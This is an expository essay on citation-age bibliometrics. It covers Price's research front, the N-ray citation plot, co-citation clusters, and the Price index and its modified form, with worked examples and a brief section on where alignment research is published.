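# Price's research front and the recency of citations as a sign of a fast-moving field

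## How the age of cited work is measured

The age of the work that papers cite is one of the older measurements in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. If most of what a field cites is a year or two old, that can mean its researchers move fast, with each result building on the one before, but it can also have other causes. A field that has grown tenfold in five years has hardly any old papers to cite, so its citations would be mostly recent whatever its researchers were doing. Citations would also be mostly recent in a field whose members had stopped reading older work.

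In *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007) trace research on the subject to a 1927 paper and note that most of the many studies since then aimed to help libraries manage their shelves. A library that knows how fast old volumes fall out of use can decide which ones to keep within reach.

Derek de Solla Price (1922–83) used the same sort of counting to study science itself. He took a doctorate in experimental physics in London, turned to history while teaching applied mathematics in Singapore, and later led Yale's new department of the history of science and medicine, as three of his students recall in Yagi, Badash and Beaver (1996), *Derek J. de S. Price (1922-83)*. By early 1963 he had met Eugene Garfield, who was developing the Science Citation Index, a record of which papers cite which, and through Garfield he got data that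 hardly anyone else could use. In 1965 he described the "research front", the small recent part of a literature that new papers cite heavily and tie closely together.

### References, citations and dates

A reference is an entry in a paper's list of earlier work, and a citation is the same link counted for the work listed. If a 2025 paper lists a 2021 paper, the 2025 paper gives a reference and the 2021 paper receives a citation. People use the two words interchangeably, so the age of a field's "citations" can mean either the age of the work that the field draws on or the age of the field's own work that others still use.

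Reference age is the citing paper's publication year minus the cited item's publication year, so the link in the example has an age of 4. Counting in whole years is imprecise. A January 2025 paper that cites one from December 2024 gives a reference age of 1, though the two appeared only weeks apart, while a December 2025 paper that cites one from January 2025 gives an age of 0. This rounding matters little in a literature where typical ages are around ten years, but where they are one or two years, the rounding error can be as large as the age itself.

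Persson (2005), in *Exploring the Analytical Potential of Comparing Citing and Cited Source Items*, puts papers in chronological order and counts how many places apart the citing and cited papers are. If the 100th paper cites the 50th, the distance is 50 papers. Price had used the same idea in 1965. This method gives a more detailed picture than publication years do, but it requires a reasonable ordering of the papers, which is easy to establish for a single journal and much harder for a field spread over many outlets.

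The age of a reference also depends on which date counts as the cited work's publication date. Many papers first appear as preprints, made public before peer review or without it, and only later in a journal or at a conference. If a paper is posted in December 2023 and presented at a conference in July 2024, a reference to it in a 2025 paper is aged 2 or 1, depending on which date the bibliographer picks. *How to Create an Innovation Accelerator* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) quotes an analysis of high-energy physics in which 20% of the citations that articles received over a two-year period came before publication. If the cited work is dated by its journal issue, some of these references will have a negative age.

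Journals have a milder version of the problem, since they often release an article online before it appears in an issue. When the two dates fall in different calendar years, Clarivate, which now runs Garfield's index, uses only the online date for articles released online in 2020 or later, according to its *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026). Studies that count preprints have no comparable rule to follow, so two studies of the same field can report ages for cited work that differ by much of a year for this reason alone.

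### Growth and obsolescence

How young the lists look also depends on how fast the literature grows, which is usually expressed as the doubling time, the time in which the number of papers doubles. For steady growth at a rate *g* per year, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). Price first noticed such growth in Singapore, where he stacked a run of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in order of date and saw the piles rise exponentially. Yagi and colleagues report that his later counts of journals, articles and scientists usually gave doubling times of 10 to 15 years. Donald Beaver, one of those colleagues, found that the number of American scientific and technical journals had grown by an average of 7% a year over 180 years, doubling every 10.2 years.

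People often describe the tendency of papers to cite recent work more than old work as obsolescence, and they have long used the term loosely. Line and Sandison (1974), in *Progress in Documentation*, complained that the term was very rarely defined in the literature and that authors often took its validity and practical value for granted. The narrow sense relevant to Price's question is the fall in a paper's chance of being cited as it ages, after allowing for the growth of the literature.

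Suppose a field published 100 papers ten years ago and 200 last year, and this year's papers cite the older group 50 times and the newer group 100 times. Both groups average half a citation per paper, so the older work has not become obsolete. It makes up a smaller share of the references only because there were fewer old papers to cite. If the older group had received only 20 citations, its papers would have averaged 0.2 citations against 0.5 for the newer ones, and that difference would be obsolescence.

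Measuring decay per item goes back at least to Sandison's *The Use of Older Literature and Its Obsolescence* (1971), which proposed an "item-citation decay rate" for citation studies and a matching rate for the use of library volumes. In data from a British science reference library, the decline was only approximately exponential, and its rate differed between academic and other readers and between people updating their knowledge and people making a basic search. For some historical searches the rate was negative, meaning that older items got more use apiece than newer ones. Decay therefore depends on who is reading and for what purpose, and should not be assumed to be a fixed property of a literature.

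### The average age of ten references

If a paper's ten references are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 40 years old, their ages add up to 81, so the mean is 8.1 years. The median, which has half the ages on either side, is 3.5 years, midway between the fifth and sixth ages, 3 and 4.

The mean and the median differ because the ages are skewed. Preprints aside, an age cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, so a few old references can raise the mean a lot. The single reference aged 40 contributes 4 of the mean's 8.1 years. If it were 100 years old, the mean would rise to 14.1 and the median would stay at 3.5. Most reference lists are skewed in this way, with many recent works and a few much older ones, so many bibliometricians prefer the median. The mean is still useful, because a low median with a much higher mean is what one would expect of researchers who mostly cite new work but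 keep going back to a few old classics.

Larivière and colleagues computed both the mean and the median age of cited work for journal papers in medicine, the natural sciences and engineering from 1900 to 2004. The median held roughly steady between 1955 and 1970, while the mean, counting references up to 100 years old, fell steadily from 1945 to 1975. They attributed the mean's sharper decline to its sensitivity to extremes. Someone who saw only the mean would have concluded that scientists in those decades were citing newer and newer work, although the age of the typical reference had hardly changed.

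They also had to decide how far back to count. Their database contained errors in the dates of cited papers, with years such as "15" or "1397". If the oldest entry in the ten-item list above were misdated to 1397, a 2004 paper would appear to cite something 607 years old, and the mean age would rise from 8.1 to 64.8. They therefore ignored everything older than 100 years, which removed about 1% of references, and then repeated the work with a 20-year limit. In the ten-item list, the 20-year limit removes the oldest reference and lowers the mean to 4.6 and the median to 3. They call any such limit "necessarily arbitrary", and an average reference age means little unless the limit is stated.

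Clarivate computes a median slightly differently. Its procedure, set out in *Cited Half-Life*, orders all the citations by the year of the cited item and splits them in half. If the split falls within one year's citations, that year is divided in proportion. In Clarivate's example for 2015, the split falls in 2011, with 60 of that year's citations on the younger side and 40 on the older. The result is 4.6 years, made up of the four full years from 2015 back to 2012 plus 0.6 of 2011. Because the current year counts as a full year, the same procedure gives 4.0 for the ten references, against a plain median of 3.5, though a difference of half a year matters little for an old discipline.

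Writers use "half-life" to mean different things. Journal Citation Reports' *Glossary* distinguishes a journal's citing half-life, the median age of the articles that the journal cites, from its cited half-life, the median age of the journal's own articles that others cite in a given year. A journal founded three years ago must have a very short cited half-life, but it may cite work from the nineteenth century. Line and Sandison mention a third meaning, the time in which an item receives half of all the uses it will ever get. Only the citing half-life is an average of reference ages. The Price index also describes reference lists, but as the percentage of references no more than five years old, which is 60% for the ten references.

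### Looking back and following forward

The figures for the ten references all come from synchronous studies, in which researchers tabulate the ages of the works cited by a single year's papers. A diachronous study instead follows the citations that a set of papers, say those of 2015, receives in 2016, 2017 and so on. In their 1974 review, Line and Sandison also distinguished a third type, diasynchronous, which compares the age distributions of cited work at different dates. Larivière and colleagues classify their study as diasynchronous because they repeat the synchronous measurement for each year from 1900 to 2004 and compare the results.

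Most studies use synchronous counts, which are easy to make because they need only a single year's reference lists. They have the weakness shown in the example of the 100 and 200 papers. *Does Physics Literature Obsolesce?* points out that such counts cannot show how the use of a given item changes unless one allows for changes in the size of the literature. It followed individual physics articles instead.

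Following papers forward removes that difficulty, since the papers of 2015 are the same papers in every later year. But as a literature grows, more papers can cite the 2015 set, and Larivière and colleagues found that the number of references per paper had also risen enormously since the mid-1960s. The 2015 papers could therefore collect more citations each year even while a new paper's chance of citing any one of them was falling. The method also takes years to give results. A researcher in 2026 can say how the papers of 2006 have aged but can say very little about those of 2024, which is a problem in a field where much of the work is that new.

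### Price's immediacy effect and the immediacy index

In synchronous counts, papers cite recent work more often than the number of recent papers alone would explain. Price called this pattern immediacy. It is measured by comparing citations per paper for newer and older work. If papers from the past few years each receive three citations a year and papers from twenty years ago each receive one, the recent papers are cited three times as often as their number alone would explain.

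Clarivate's *Journal Immediacy Index* defines a different measure, the journal immediacy index, as the average number of times an article in a journal is cited in the year it is published. A journal that published 200 articles in 2025, which together received 50 citations that year, has an index of 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. Of the ten references above, only the one aged 0 could count towards any journal's index.

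The immediacy index excludes older papers, so it cannot be used to tell whether researchers favour new work over old. It also depends on when in the year an article appears. A January article has eleven months in which to attract a citation and a December article has almost none, so journals with frequent issues have an advantage, as Clarivate warns. Clarivate also notes that citations usually take several years to peak. A field could therefore show a strong immediacy effect, with heavy citing of papers two or three years old, while its journals had quite low immediacy indices.

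### Alignment research and where it appears

Price and Garfield counted journal articles, which have volumes, dates and formal reference lists. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend, mostly appears elsewhere. Much of it is experimental machine learning, and some is closer to philosophy or mathematics. Researchers present part of it at large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They post most of those papers on arXiv, a preprint server founded in 1991, along with many that never go to a conference. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish reports on their own websites. Researchers also post much discussion and a fair number of original results on LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009, and on the Alignment Forum, a smaller companion site for technical work that opened in 2018.

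Classical citation statistics work poorly for alignment research, which mixes formal papers with forum posts. Larivière and colleagues counted the references in articles, review articles and meeting abstracts. Journal Citation Reports classes references to bare web addresses as "non-traditional" and lists them with non-research material such as press releases and court decisions. A standard count may therefore leave out an alignment paper's reference to a forum post, and a forum post that links to papers in its running text has no reference list to count. Because the forums are young, most of the missing references are probably recent, so a count limited to formal publications would make the field's reading look older than it is.

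## The research front in Price's 1965 paper

Price described the research front in "Networks of Scientific Papers", which *Science* published on 30 July 1965. Using Garfield's counts for the literature of 1961, he studied how a year's new papers cite earlier ones and found two patterns in their reference lists. Some references are spread thinly over the archive, meaning everything published before, and the rest go to the research front.

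### One year in an idealised field

Price began with a field of 100 papers that gains seven new papers in a year. If each new paper contains about 15 references, the seven contain about 105, or slightly more than one for each old paper. He took one citation per paper per year as the average for science as a whole.

Garfield's counts showed that citations were unevenly distributed. In any given year, about 35% of existing papers received no citations, 49% received one, and the remaining 16% received an average of 3.2 each, so the overall average was almost exactly one per paper. The top 1% averaged 12. Papers' ranks changed from year to year, because heavy citation seemed to come in what Price called "rather capricious bursts".

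He then described the small field in rounder numbers. Of the 100 old papers, 40 receive no citations in a year, 50 receive one and 10 receive more than one. This time he counted only references to journal papers, about 13 in each new paper and 91 in all, and supposed that about ten of them lead outside the field. Of the remaining 81, 50 go to the papers cited once and 31 go to the ten papers cited more than once, about three each.

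Price wrote that half the references go singly to about half of the old papers, while the other half tie the new papers to a quite small group. In his drawing, only 31 of the 81 references, or 38%, go to the small group, so "half" is too high, but the pattern still holds. Several new papers cite the same ten old papers, which connects the new papers to one another in a way that single citations do not. Price compared this to knitting, with each year's papers stitched to a narrow strip of earlier ones. He called this strip, his active research front, a "growing tip or epidermal layer".

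The drawing has no dates in it, so the ten papers could be classics from decades back. Price found further evidence in the 1961 counts that they were mostly recent. Of all the papers cited that year, 21% dated from before 1953, compared with only 7% of those cited four or more times.

### How the references of 1961 divide

Price used older papers to estimate how often scientists would cite recent papers if they had no preference for them. The number of citations made in 1961 to each year's papers halved about every 13.5 years going back in time, which he attributed entirely to the growth of the literature. If he was right, a 1961 paper was about as likely to cite any given paper from 1900 as any given paper from 1930, and a paper's age stopped affecting its chance of being cited once it was about 15 years old.

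Price's argument is somewhat circular, because he took the growth rate of the literature from the citation curve and then used it to conclude that citations per paper stayed level. But the curve's dips for papers from the two world wars support him. Each time, citations fell to about half the normal level, returning to the earlier trend by 1926 and 1950 respectively. Scientists published less in wartime, so citations do seem to follow the number of papers available.

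Belver Griffith, an information scientist at Drexel University, re-examined the same curve with later data and doubted that old papers stop ageing. In *Derek Price's Puzzles*, Griffith (1988) estimated that citations to the older literature fall by about 5% for each year back. He attributed about four points of that to the literature's growth and one to ageing. He recalled that Price had felt strongly on the point, for reasons he found "totally unfathomable". A loss of 1% a year is small, but it means that citations are spread only roughly evenly across the archive.

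Papers less than 15 years old were cited much more often than the baseline of once per paper per year. The rate was a little under twice the baseline at 15 years, about three times at seven years and about four times at five years. It peaked at about six times for papers two and a half years old, then dropped for the newest ones, which few authors had had time to notice. Price added that faster growth of the literature since the First World War might account for part of this rise. He attributed the rest to the immediacy effect, whose size surprised him.

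Griffith was less sure that the effect was a permanent feature of science. In Price's data the raised part of the curve starts with papers from about 1915. In citations from 1974 and 1975 it starts around 1927, and in those from 1986 around 1939, so it always covers roughly the last fifty years. But in citations from physics journals of the 1920s, Griffith found that papers from 1905 and 1910 did not become less cited over the decade, although they were at most 25 years old. He suspected that the rapid ageing of scientific papers began only in the 1920s, which Price had no earlier index to check.

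Price calculated that about 70% of the references would produce the 13.5-year curve, with no preference for any period, and about 30% made up the hump above it. Half of that 30% went to papers between one and six years old.

The 70% of references spread evenly over the literature also includes recent papers. In a literature that doubles every 13.5 years, about 23% of all papers are less than five years old at any time, so about 16 of the 70 references would go to such papers. The 30% includes only references to recent work beyond these.

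The figure of 30% is also an average over all papers. If every paper followed the same pattern, each would give 30% of its references to the front. If half of all papers instead cited evenly across the whole literature, the other half would have to give 60% of their references to recent work to produce the same average. Price guessed that the truth lay somewhere between these cases. He wrote that about half the references in papers were tight links to rather recent papers, which he called a rough guess. His arithmetic does not support this for references as a whole, because the overall share is 30% in both cases, but a figure near one half could hold for papers that do work at a front.

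In the same year, Price (1965) gave historians of science a shorter account without the statistics, *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*. It separated the two processes more sharply: the archive yields an average of one citation per paper per year, spread almost at random, while the preference for recent papers has a half-life of only two or three years. Price also wrote that a paper's citation rate halves in ten years while the number of papers able to cite it doubles, so it collects about the same number of citations each year. In *Science* he gave the interval as 13.5 years, and the difference gives some idea of how approximate these figures were.

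### Two hundred papers on N-rays

The index covered all of science at once, so Price could not use it to show a single front. He wanted a field small and isolated enough to plot every reference in it, and he chose the literature on N-rays, a kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903. That literature consisted of 200 papers, most of them from around 1904.

The plot lists the papers by date along the top, with the earliest at the left, and again down the side. Each dot marks a citation, in the column of the later paper and the row of the earlier one. Papers cite only what came before them, so the dots fill a triangle with the diagonal as its long edge. A dot close to the diagonal is a reference to a paper that had only just appeared. A review, which cites many papers, makes a vertical line of dots, and a classic that authors keep citing makes a horizontal one.

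Price saw a dense band of dots along the diagonal. He wrote in the text that it covered the 30 or 40 papers immediately before each citing paper, but in the caption he gave about 50, and Griffith read the plot the same way. According to Price, about half the references fell in the band and the other half were scattered uniformly over the rest. The first dozen papers cited one another especially heavily, which Price took to be typical of a new field.

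The even split between recent and older references is weaker evidence of a preference for recent work than it looks, because random citation would produce about the same split. Suppose each of the 200 papers gave the same number of references and picked them at random from the papers before it. Early papers would have to cite recent ones, since the thirtieth paper has only 29 predecessors. Overall, about 48% of references would go to the 35 papers just before the citing one, and about 60% to the previous 50. The later columns are better evidence. An author there had 150 or more earlier papers to choose from and, unless writing a review, still mostly cited the last 50.

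The idea of a scattered half also doesn't quite fit Price's caption, where he remarked that there was little background noise apart from the front and the reviews. If so, most of the references outside the band came from the reviews, and ordinary N-ray papers made little use of the older literature.

From the plot, Price thought that a field needs a review after every 30 or 40 papers, to replace those that have fallen behind the research front. If authors cite only the last 35 papers or so, then once another 35 have appeared, nobody is citing the earlier batch directly, and someone has to summarize its results for later readers. This is a persuasive account of what reviews are for, but the interval of 30 or 40 papers rests on one literature with four reviews in 200 papers, or one for every 50. A field with longer reference lists, or one that splits into subfields as it grows, might need reviews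 at quite different intervals.

### A front around a false finding

N-rays did not exist. Griffith describes them as an artefact of poor laboratory controls, and their literature as beginning with the announcement of the discovery and ending with a letter to *Nature* explaining the errors. A handful of papers appeared after the letter only because it was too late to withdraw them. Price knew all this and had already written about Blondlot as a case in which the normal safeguards against self-deception had failed. The error also made the literature convenient to plot, because a real kind of radiation would have spread into the rest of physics and the papers on it would have had no clear end.

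The clearest research front in Price's paper formed around N-rays, which do not exist. The band of dots near the diagonal shows that authors read one another's latest papers and thought them worth citing. The dots would have fallen in much the same places if the rays had been real. A reference that reports a failure to reproduce an experiment makes the same dot as one that builds on the experiment.

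Price wanted the research front to explain cumulation, the building of new results on earlier ones. He believed that having a front distinguished the sciences from other scholarship and was connected with their ability to accumulate so quickly. The N-ray papers did build on earlier ones, but physics gained almost nothing from them except a warning. A tight front may be necessary for fast cumulation, but finding one does not establish that a field is accumulating true results.

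Tight citation is not in itself a sign of error, because a group that follows its own latest papers closely can also find its mistakes quickly. The N-ray literature, for example, ended within a few years. The reference network cannot show whether a group is repeating mistakes or correcting them, so someone has to check the results.

The plot also differs from the 1961 figures in that distance from the diagonal is measured in papers, while the 1961 curve measures years. The two measures need not agree. The N-ray literature was so short-lived that every reference from one N-ray paper to another was recent by the calendar, including those that fell far outside the band. In a field that publishes thousands of papers a year, a front 50 papers deep could cover only a few days.

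### Sciences and other scholarship

Price's main contrast in the 1965 paper was between science and other scholarship, but he had little data on other scholarship. Franssen and Wouters point out in *Science and its significant other* (2017) that the Science Citation Index left out humanities journals, apart from those in the history and philosophy of science. The N-ray literature he also used was in physics. His claim that other scholarship lacks a research front was therefore a conjecture when he made it. Franssen and Wouters also note that the paper did not include an empirical study of the differences between disciplines. Price made that comparison in 1970, with the index that now carries his name.

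In his 1965 paper, Price took his comparison of the sciences from R. E. Burton and R. W. Kebler, who wrote on the "half-life" of scientific and technical literatures in 1960. They had conjectured that periodical literature mixes a classic part, which stays in use for a long time, with an ephemeral part that soon drops out of use. Price found their evidence somewhat tenuous but thought his own figures confirmed the conjecture. He repeated their tentative ranking, in which mathematics, geology and botany were strongly classic, physics and several branches of engineering were strongly ephemeral, and chemistry and physiology were fairly evenly mixed.

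Price connected this with what scientists need from a library. Someone working at a front needs an alerting service that reports what colleagues have just published. In subjects that draw on their whole past, people have instead periodically gathered the accumulated knowledge into books, or into a lasting classification, as in taxonomy. He expected a large body of literature to fall between the two.

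In the companion paper, Price proposed ranking all fields from science to non-science by how much research-front structure their citation networks contained. By this test, much of the literature that people call technological seemed to be non-scientific. Burton and Kebler, however, found that chemical, mechanical and metallurgical engineering have strongly ephemeral literatures. These findings can both be true if engineers cite recent papers but not the same ones, since a front requires many new papers to cite the same few earlier ones. The age of references doesn't measure this convergence, so a field could cite mostly recent work and have no front in Price's full sense.

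### The retest by Baldi and Hargens

More than twenty years after Price drew his plot, Griffith observed that no other paper had one like it and that similar plots for other specialties would allow proper comparisons. Baldi and Hargens supplied such plots in *Reexamining Price's Conjectures on the Structure of Reference Networks* (1997). They replicated the N-ray analysis and added special relativity theory, spatial diffusion modelling (how things such as innovations spread across a territory), and role algebra analysis (a mathematical treatment of roles in social networks). They tested Price's claim that natural scientists cite recent papers disproportionately often, and his later conjectures that this tendency is weaker in the social sciences and perhaps absent in the humanities.

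The N-ray network, the one example Price had used to illustrate these ideas, gave them little support, but the other three literatures were generally consistent with them.

The two sociologists had found the problem with the N-ray case when they first went back to those papers. They separated out self-citations and references that rejected the cited paper, both of which are fairly uncommon in most scientific literatures but were very common in this one. Self-citations accounted for most of the apparent preference for recent papers, mainly because of the character of the journal in which most of the N-ray papers appeared. The sociologists also estimated that Price's plot contained about 390 references, roughly half of them in the four reviews. Without the reviews and the self-citations, little remains of the band that Price took for a community following its front.

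Persson found a similar but much milder tendency in the journal *Scientometrics*. In links between papers in the journal, authors reached back an average of 283 papers when citing themselves and 441 when citing others. But self-citations made up only 14% of these links, so they could not have dominated the plot as they did for N-rays. Persson chose to draw the front as the 100 papers before each citing paper, although the average link went back 419. The dots do thicken near the diagonal, but many of the links reached beyond that band.

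Contrary to Price's scheme, the two social science literatures in the 1997 retest looked more like what he had claimed for the humanities than like something halfway between the humanities and physics. Baldi and Hargens concluded that reference networks may come in more varieties than Price expected.

Hargens (2000), in *Using the literature*, extended this work to networks from several disciplines. Some groups cited recent work heavily and others kept citing a few founding papers, but the differences did not follow a simple scale from physical science through behavioural science to the humanities. Hargens then read the passages containing the references. Authors cited founding papers heavily to illustrate a perspective or general approach, and less to support a specific point. Two fields could therefore differ in the age of their references because their authors cite for different purposes,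 even if both are making progress.

### Research fronts as clusters of papers

"Research front" has since acquired another meaning, which comes from a different part of Price's paper. There he compared the front of science to knitting that dropped stitches always divided into small strips, each the work of at most a few hundred people. He hoped that someone would work out how to map these strips. In the companion paper he described them as clumps, typically with about 100 authors each and far more links within clumps than between them.

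Henry Small (1973) proposed a method for finding such groups in *Co-citation in the scientific literature*. He defined co-citation as the number of times that later papers cite two documents together. If 30 papers each list both A and B, the pair has a co-citation frequency of 30, even if neither A nor B cites the other. Small built networks from such pairs in particle physics. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same work. That link is fixed on publication, whereas a co-citation count can keep rising for as long as people cite the pair.

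A program can build a front from co-cited pairs by starting with one document, collecting the documents that others cite with it, and repeating the process for those. According to Clarivate, a single pair can mark a small front, but active fronts usually involve several interrelated pairs. In Clarivate's current database, *Research Fronts* defines a front as a cluster of highly cited "core papers" from a five-year period. The procedure discards pairs with very low co-citation counts and rescales the remaining counts before grouping the pairs.

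Garfield's definition of a research front, as quoted in *Past, Present, and Future of Groundwater Remediation Research*, includes both the cluster and the articles that cite it. The information scientist Chen defines a research front as "an emergent and transient grouping of concepts and underlying research issues", which refers to ideas and does not mention papers.

These clusters support different conclusions from Price's front. A two-year-old paper with a single citation may lie inside Price's band, but it could not become a core paper. Clarivate's core papers are recent because the company chose a five-year period, so their recency is not evidence of the habits of the people who cite them. Griffith also objected that co-citation clusters have no time dimension of their own, and that related clusters overlap so little from year to year that a specialty is hard to follow. He thought Price's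 plot would complement them well.

The older sense of "research front" is still in use. *RPYS i/o* (2016), which introduces a web tool for plotting the years of cited works against the years of the papers that cite them, uses the term for the dark line along the diagonal that marks citations to work two or three years old. Citations to long-lived books such as Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1970) appear well away from that line. A list of co-cited clusters would not show what share of a field's references falls on the diagonal.

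## The Price index and the ranking of fields by hardness

Price claimed that the sciences have a research front and other scholarship has none, so he needed a number that anyone could calculate for both a physics journal and a history journal. In 1970 he used the Price index, the share of references no more than five years old, to rank fields from hard science down to what he called nonscience.

### Storer's tables and initials

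In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* (1986), the sociologist Robert Merton and Garfield trace the contrast between hard and soft to Bertrand Russell, who applied it to data in his 1914 Lowell Lectures. Norman Storer tried to measure it in a 1967 article. As Franssen and Wouters recount it, Storer thought that people call a science hard when its knowledge is tightly integrated, usually with the help of mathematics. Colleagues in such a field can tell fairly easily whether a new result is right, which makes publishing riskier. Storer expected this risk to make scientists deal with one another more impersonally.

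He took two journals in each of ten fields and examined one issue of each from 1926, 1936, 1946, 1956 and 1966. He counted tables as a sign of the use of mathematics, and references that gave authors' initials instead of first names as a sign of impersonality. Physics, chemistry and biochemistry came out at the hard end, botany, zoology and economics in the middle, and sociology, political science and psychology at the soft end. History journals had so few tables and initials that he dropped them.

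As intended, the order matches what most people would have guessed beforehand, but the signs are weak evidence of hardness. An editor's house style can determine whether a reference list includes initials, and a botanist may publish tables of measurements without a tight theory to fit them into.

### Price's 1970 chapter

Price began his chapter, "Citation Measures of Hard Science, Soft Science, Technology, and Nonscience", from Storer's article, but he wanted to measure cumulation, by which he meant more than growth. He wrote that the humanities grew perhaps almost as fast as the sciences and also had specialties and fashions, but lacked the sciences' tightly integrated structure. He also thought it a mistake to separate a field's knowledge from its members' behavior, because exact and fairly certain findings require a special kind of relationship between the people who produce them. Reference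 lists record some of that relationship.

Wouters (1999), in *The Citation Culture*, counts a reference as recent if it was published less than six years before the citing paper. The ten-reference list used earlier, with ages of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15 and 40, has six recent references, so its index is 60%.

"Less than six years" covers ages 0 to 5, which is six calendar years. Taking "the last five years" to mean ages 0 to 4 gives the same 60% here, because none of the ten references is exactly five years old, but it would give a lower result for most real lists. Counting references up to ten years old raises the figure for this list to 80%, so a "Price index" with a ten-year window can't be compared with Price's own values.

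Price applied the index to 162 journals. Physics and biochemistry scored 60% to 70%, the social sciences clustered around 42%, and the humanities fell between 10% and 30%. For comparison, he estimated that the index would be between 22% and 39% even if authors had no preference for recent work, because a growing literature always contains many recent papers. A field that was all research front, with no archive, might reach 75% to 80%.

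Against those benchmarks, physics and biochemistry were close to being all research front. The social sciences scored only slightly above what growth of the literature could produce without any preference for new work. Some of the humanities journals scored well below that level, which suggests that their authors favoured older writing.

Price wrote that a subject with a high index tries "to grow from the skin rather than from the body". In a subject with a low index, scholars have to digest everything that came before and let it mature before they can say something new about the same sorts of questions. In hard science, knowledge is settled enough, at least for a while, that people can work at the research front, where dealing with their peers matters as much as the store of accepted wisdom. Price used the word metabolism for this contrast, which fits because the index describes how soon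 a field takes in new work.

Price's result is better read as a ranking of fields with gaps in it than as a set of cut-offs. Wouters's summary of the chapter gives no threshold. In that summary, 60% is the lower end of the range for physics and biochemistry, and 42% is the middle of a cluster of social science journals. A field that scored 50% would count as hard science if the cut-off were 42% but not if it were 60%. A boundary at 21%, half of 42%, would run through the middle of the humanities.

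Price tested the ranking by comparing it with common opinion. Perhaps his most important finding, he reported, was that the order of the index seemed to match "what we intuit as hard science, soft science, and nonscience". Franssen and Wouters see the same strategy in Storer, who also looked for variables that fitted ideas people already had. Such agreement is some evidence that the index measures something real. It doesn't show which is right when the index and intuition differ, because intuition was the standard for judging the index.

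In *Using the archive*, a 1985 review of later research, Cozzens concluded that the evidence supported Price. On this view, sciences differ essentially in how scientists in small groups with a shared focus use one another's results, and referencing patterns give an indication of this. In 1986, Merton and Garfield were more guarded and called the hypothesis that older references mark softer scholarship "still on trial". In 1999, Wouters cited 1989 work by the bibliometrician Henk Moed that found significant differences in the index within the natural sciences, and called Price's interpretation of the index an oversimplification.

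### Mathematics and the modified index

The index and intuition disagree most about mathematics. Storer treated the use of mathematics as the main source of a science's rigour, so mathematics ought to stand at the top of any scale of hardness. But mathematicians cite old work, as Burton and Kebler had supposed when they called the field's literature strongly classic. Zhang and Glänzel (2017), in *A citation-based cross-disciplinary study on literature aging*, calculated the index for 15 broad fields from about 749,000 papers published in 1992 and 1,733,000 published in 2014. Mathematics had the lowest index in both years, 28.9% and then 24.4%, which are values for the humanities on Price's scale. In pure mathematics, the index for 2014 was 23.3% and half the references were at least 12 years old.

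One likely reason mathematicians cite old work is that a correct proof stays correct. A mathematician can use a theorem from 1960 as it stands, whereas a chemist who needs a measured value will usually prefer a recent measurement. Old references in mathematics can therefore show that the field is strongly cumulative, since new results still depend on results from decades ago. Old references in literary studies may have a different cause, such as the age of the books scholars study, but the Price index does not distinguish between these causes.

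Price could have replied that mathematics does grow from the whole body of its literature, so the index is right about it. That seems fair, but he would then have to give up the claim that the index measures hardness. It would measure only how much a field relies on its recent work, and mathematics relies on its recent work rather little while being as rigorous as any field.

A field can have a low Price index because its research front is slow, or because it cites many foundational works alongside a fast front. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior*, tried to separate these two causes. Her modified Price index divides the number of references up to five years old by the number up to ten years old. In the ten-item list, six references are no more than five years old and eight are no more than ten, so the modified index is 75%.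 It leaves out the references aged 15 and 40.

The ordinary index equals the modified index multiplied by the share of references no more than ten years old. For the list, that is 75% of 80%, or 60%. A low ordinary index can therefore come from either factor, and the index alone doesn't show which.

Milojević compared astronomy, mathematics, robotics, ecology and economics, using 213,756 articles published in 33 core journals between 1961 and 2010. From 2006 to 2010, about 30% of the references in astronomy and ecology were more than ten years old, against about 60% in mathematics. The average reference was about 18 years old in mathematics and about ten in astronomy. But the modified index was similar in every field except astronomy, whose front moved faster.

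Suppose ecology and mathematics both had a modified index of 60%. With 30% of its references older than ten years, ecology would have a Price index of 42%, about where Price's social sciences clustered. Mathematics, with 60% older than ten years, would have an index of 24%, which belongs with his humanities. Yet the two research fronts would be moving at the same speed.

Senior authors in most of the five fields cited older work on average than junior authors did. Milojević found that nearly all of the difference came from a larger share of references over ten years old. Senior authors' modified index was generally no lower, so they cited the newest work about as readily as their juniors and also cited more of the classics.

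The modified index also has weaknesses. Its ten-year limit is arbitrary and excludes forgotten 11-year-old papers along with the classics. Its scale is compressed. A field that spread its references evenly over ages 0 to 10 would score 55%, because six of those 11 years count as recent, so most real fields will fall in a narrow band above that. Growth raises the modified index for the same reason that it raises the ordinary one. Milojević's formulas also mix "less than five years" with "five years or less", which makes no difference to the ten references but could move a real field by several points, as much as the gaps between some of the fields she compared.

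### Journals and papers within one field

Price's ranking assumes that each field has a typical index value and that its journals lie near it. Cole, Cole and Dietrich found in 1978 that journals within a field differed more than fields did, and later figures also show a wide spread. Zhang and Glänzel report that the index for *Nuclear Data Sheets* was 13% in 2014, compared with 40% for the subfield of particle and nuclear physics as a whole. The journal's index is low because it mainly publishes compilations of measurements, whose compilers have to go back to the original experiments, and not because of how hard nuclear physics is.

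Wouters compared three neighbouring journals from 1979 to 1992. The *Journal of the American Society for Information Science* had an average index of 45.8%, *Scientometrics* about 42% and *Social Studies of Science* 36.8%. The last differed significantly from the other two. All three lay near Price's value for the social sciences, so the differences between them hardly undermine his broad groups, but they make finer distinctions between fields difficult.

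The age of cited references also varies among authors within a single field. In Milojević's data, references cited by astronomers who worked alone averaged 11.6 years old, while those cited by astronomers with around 50 collaborators averaged 6.9 years. If a field shifts towards large teams, its index may rise without any change in how certain or well integrated its knowledge is. Moed also suggested that a high index goes with high citation scores, so a sample of a field's leading journals might make the whole field look harder than a broader sample would.

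The index also depends on how papers are combined. Price pooled all the references in a journal for a year and calculated one percentage. Moed proposed calculating the index for each paper, then averaging the results or looking at their distribution. Suppose a journal prints one review with 100 references, 80 of them recent, and nine short papers, each with ten references, two of them recent. Pooling gives 98 recent references out of 190, or 52%, while averaging the ten papers' indices gives 26%. Price's method gives the review more weight than all the other papers together because the review has more references than they do.

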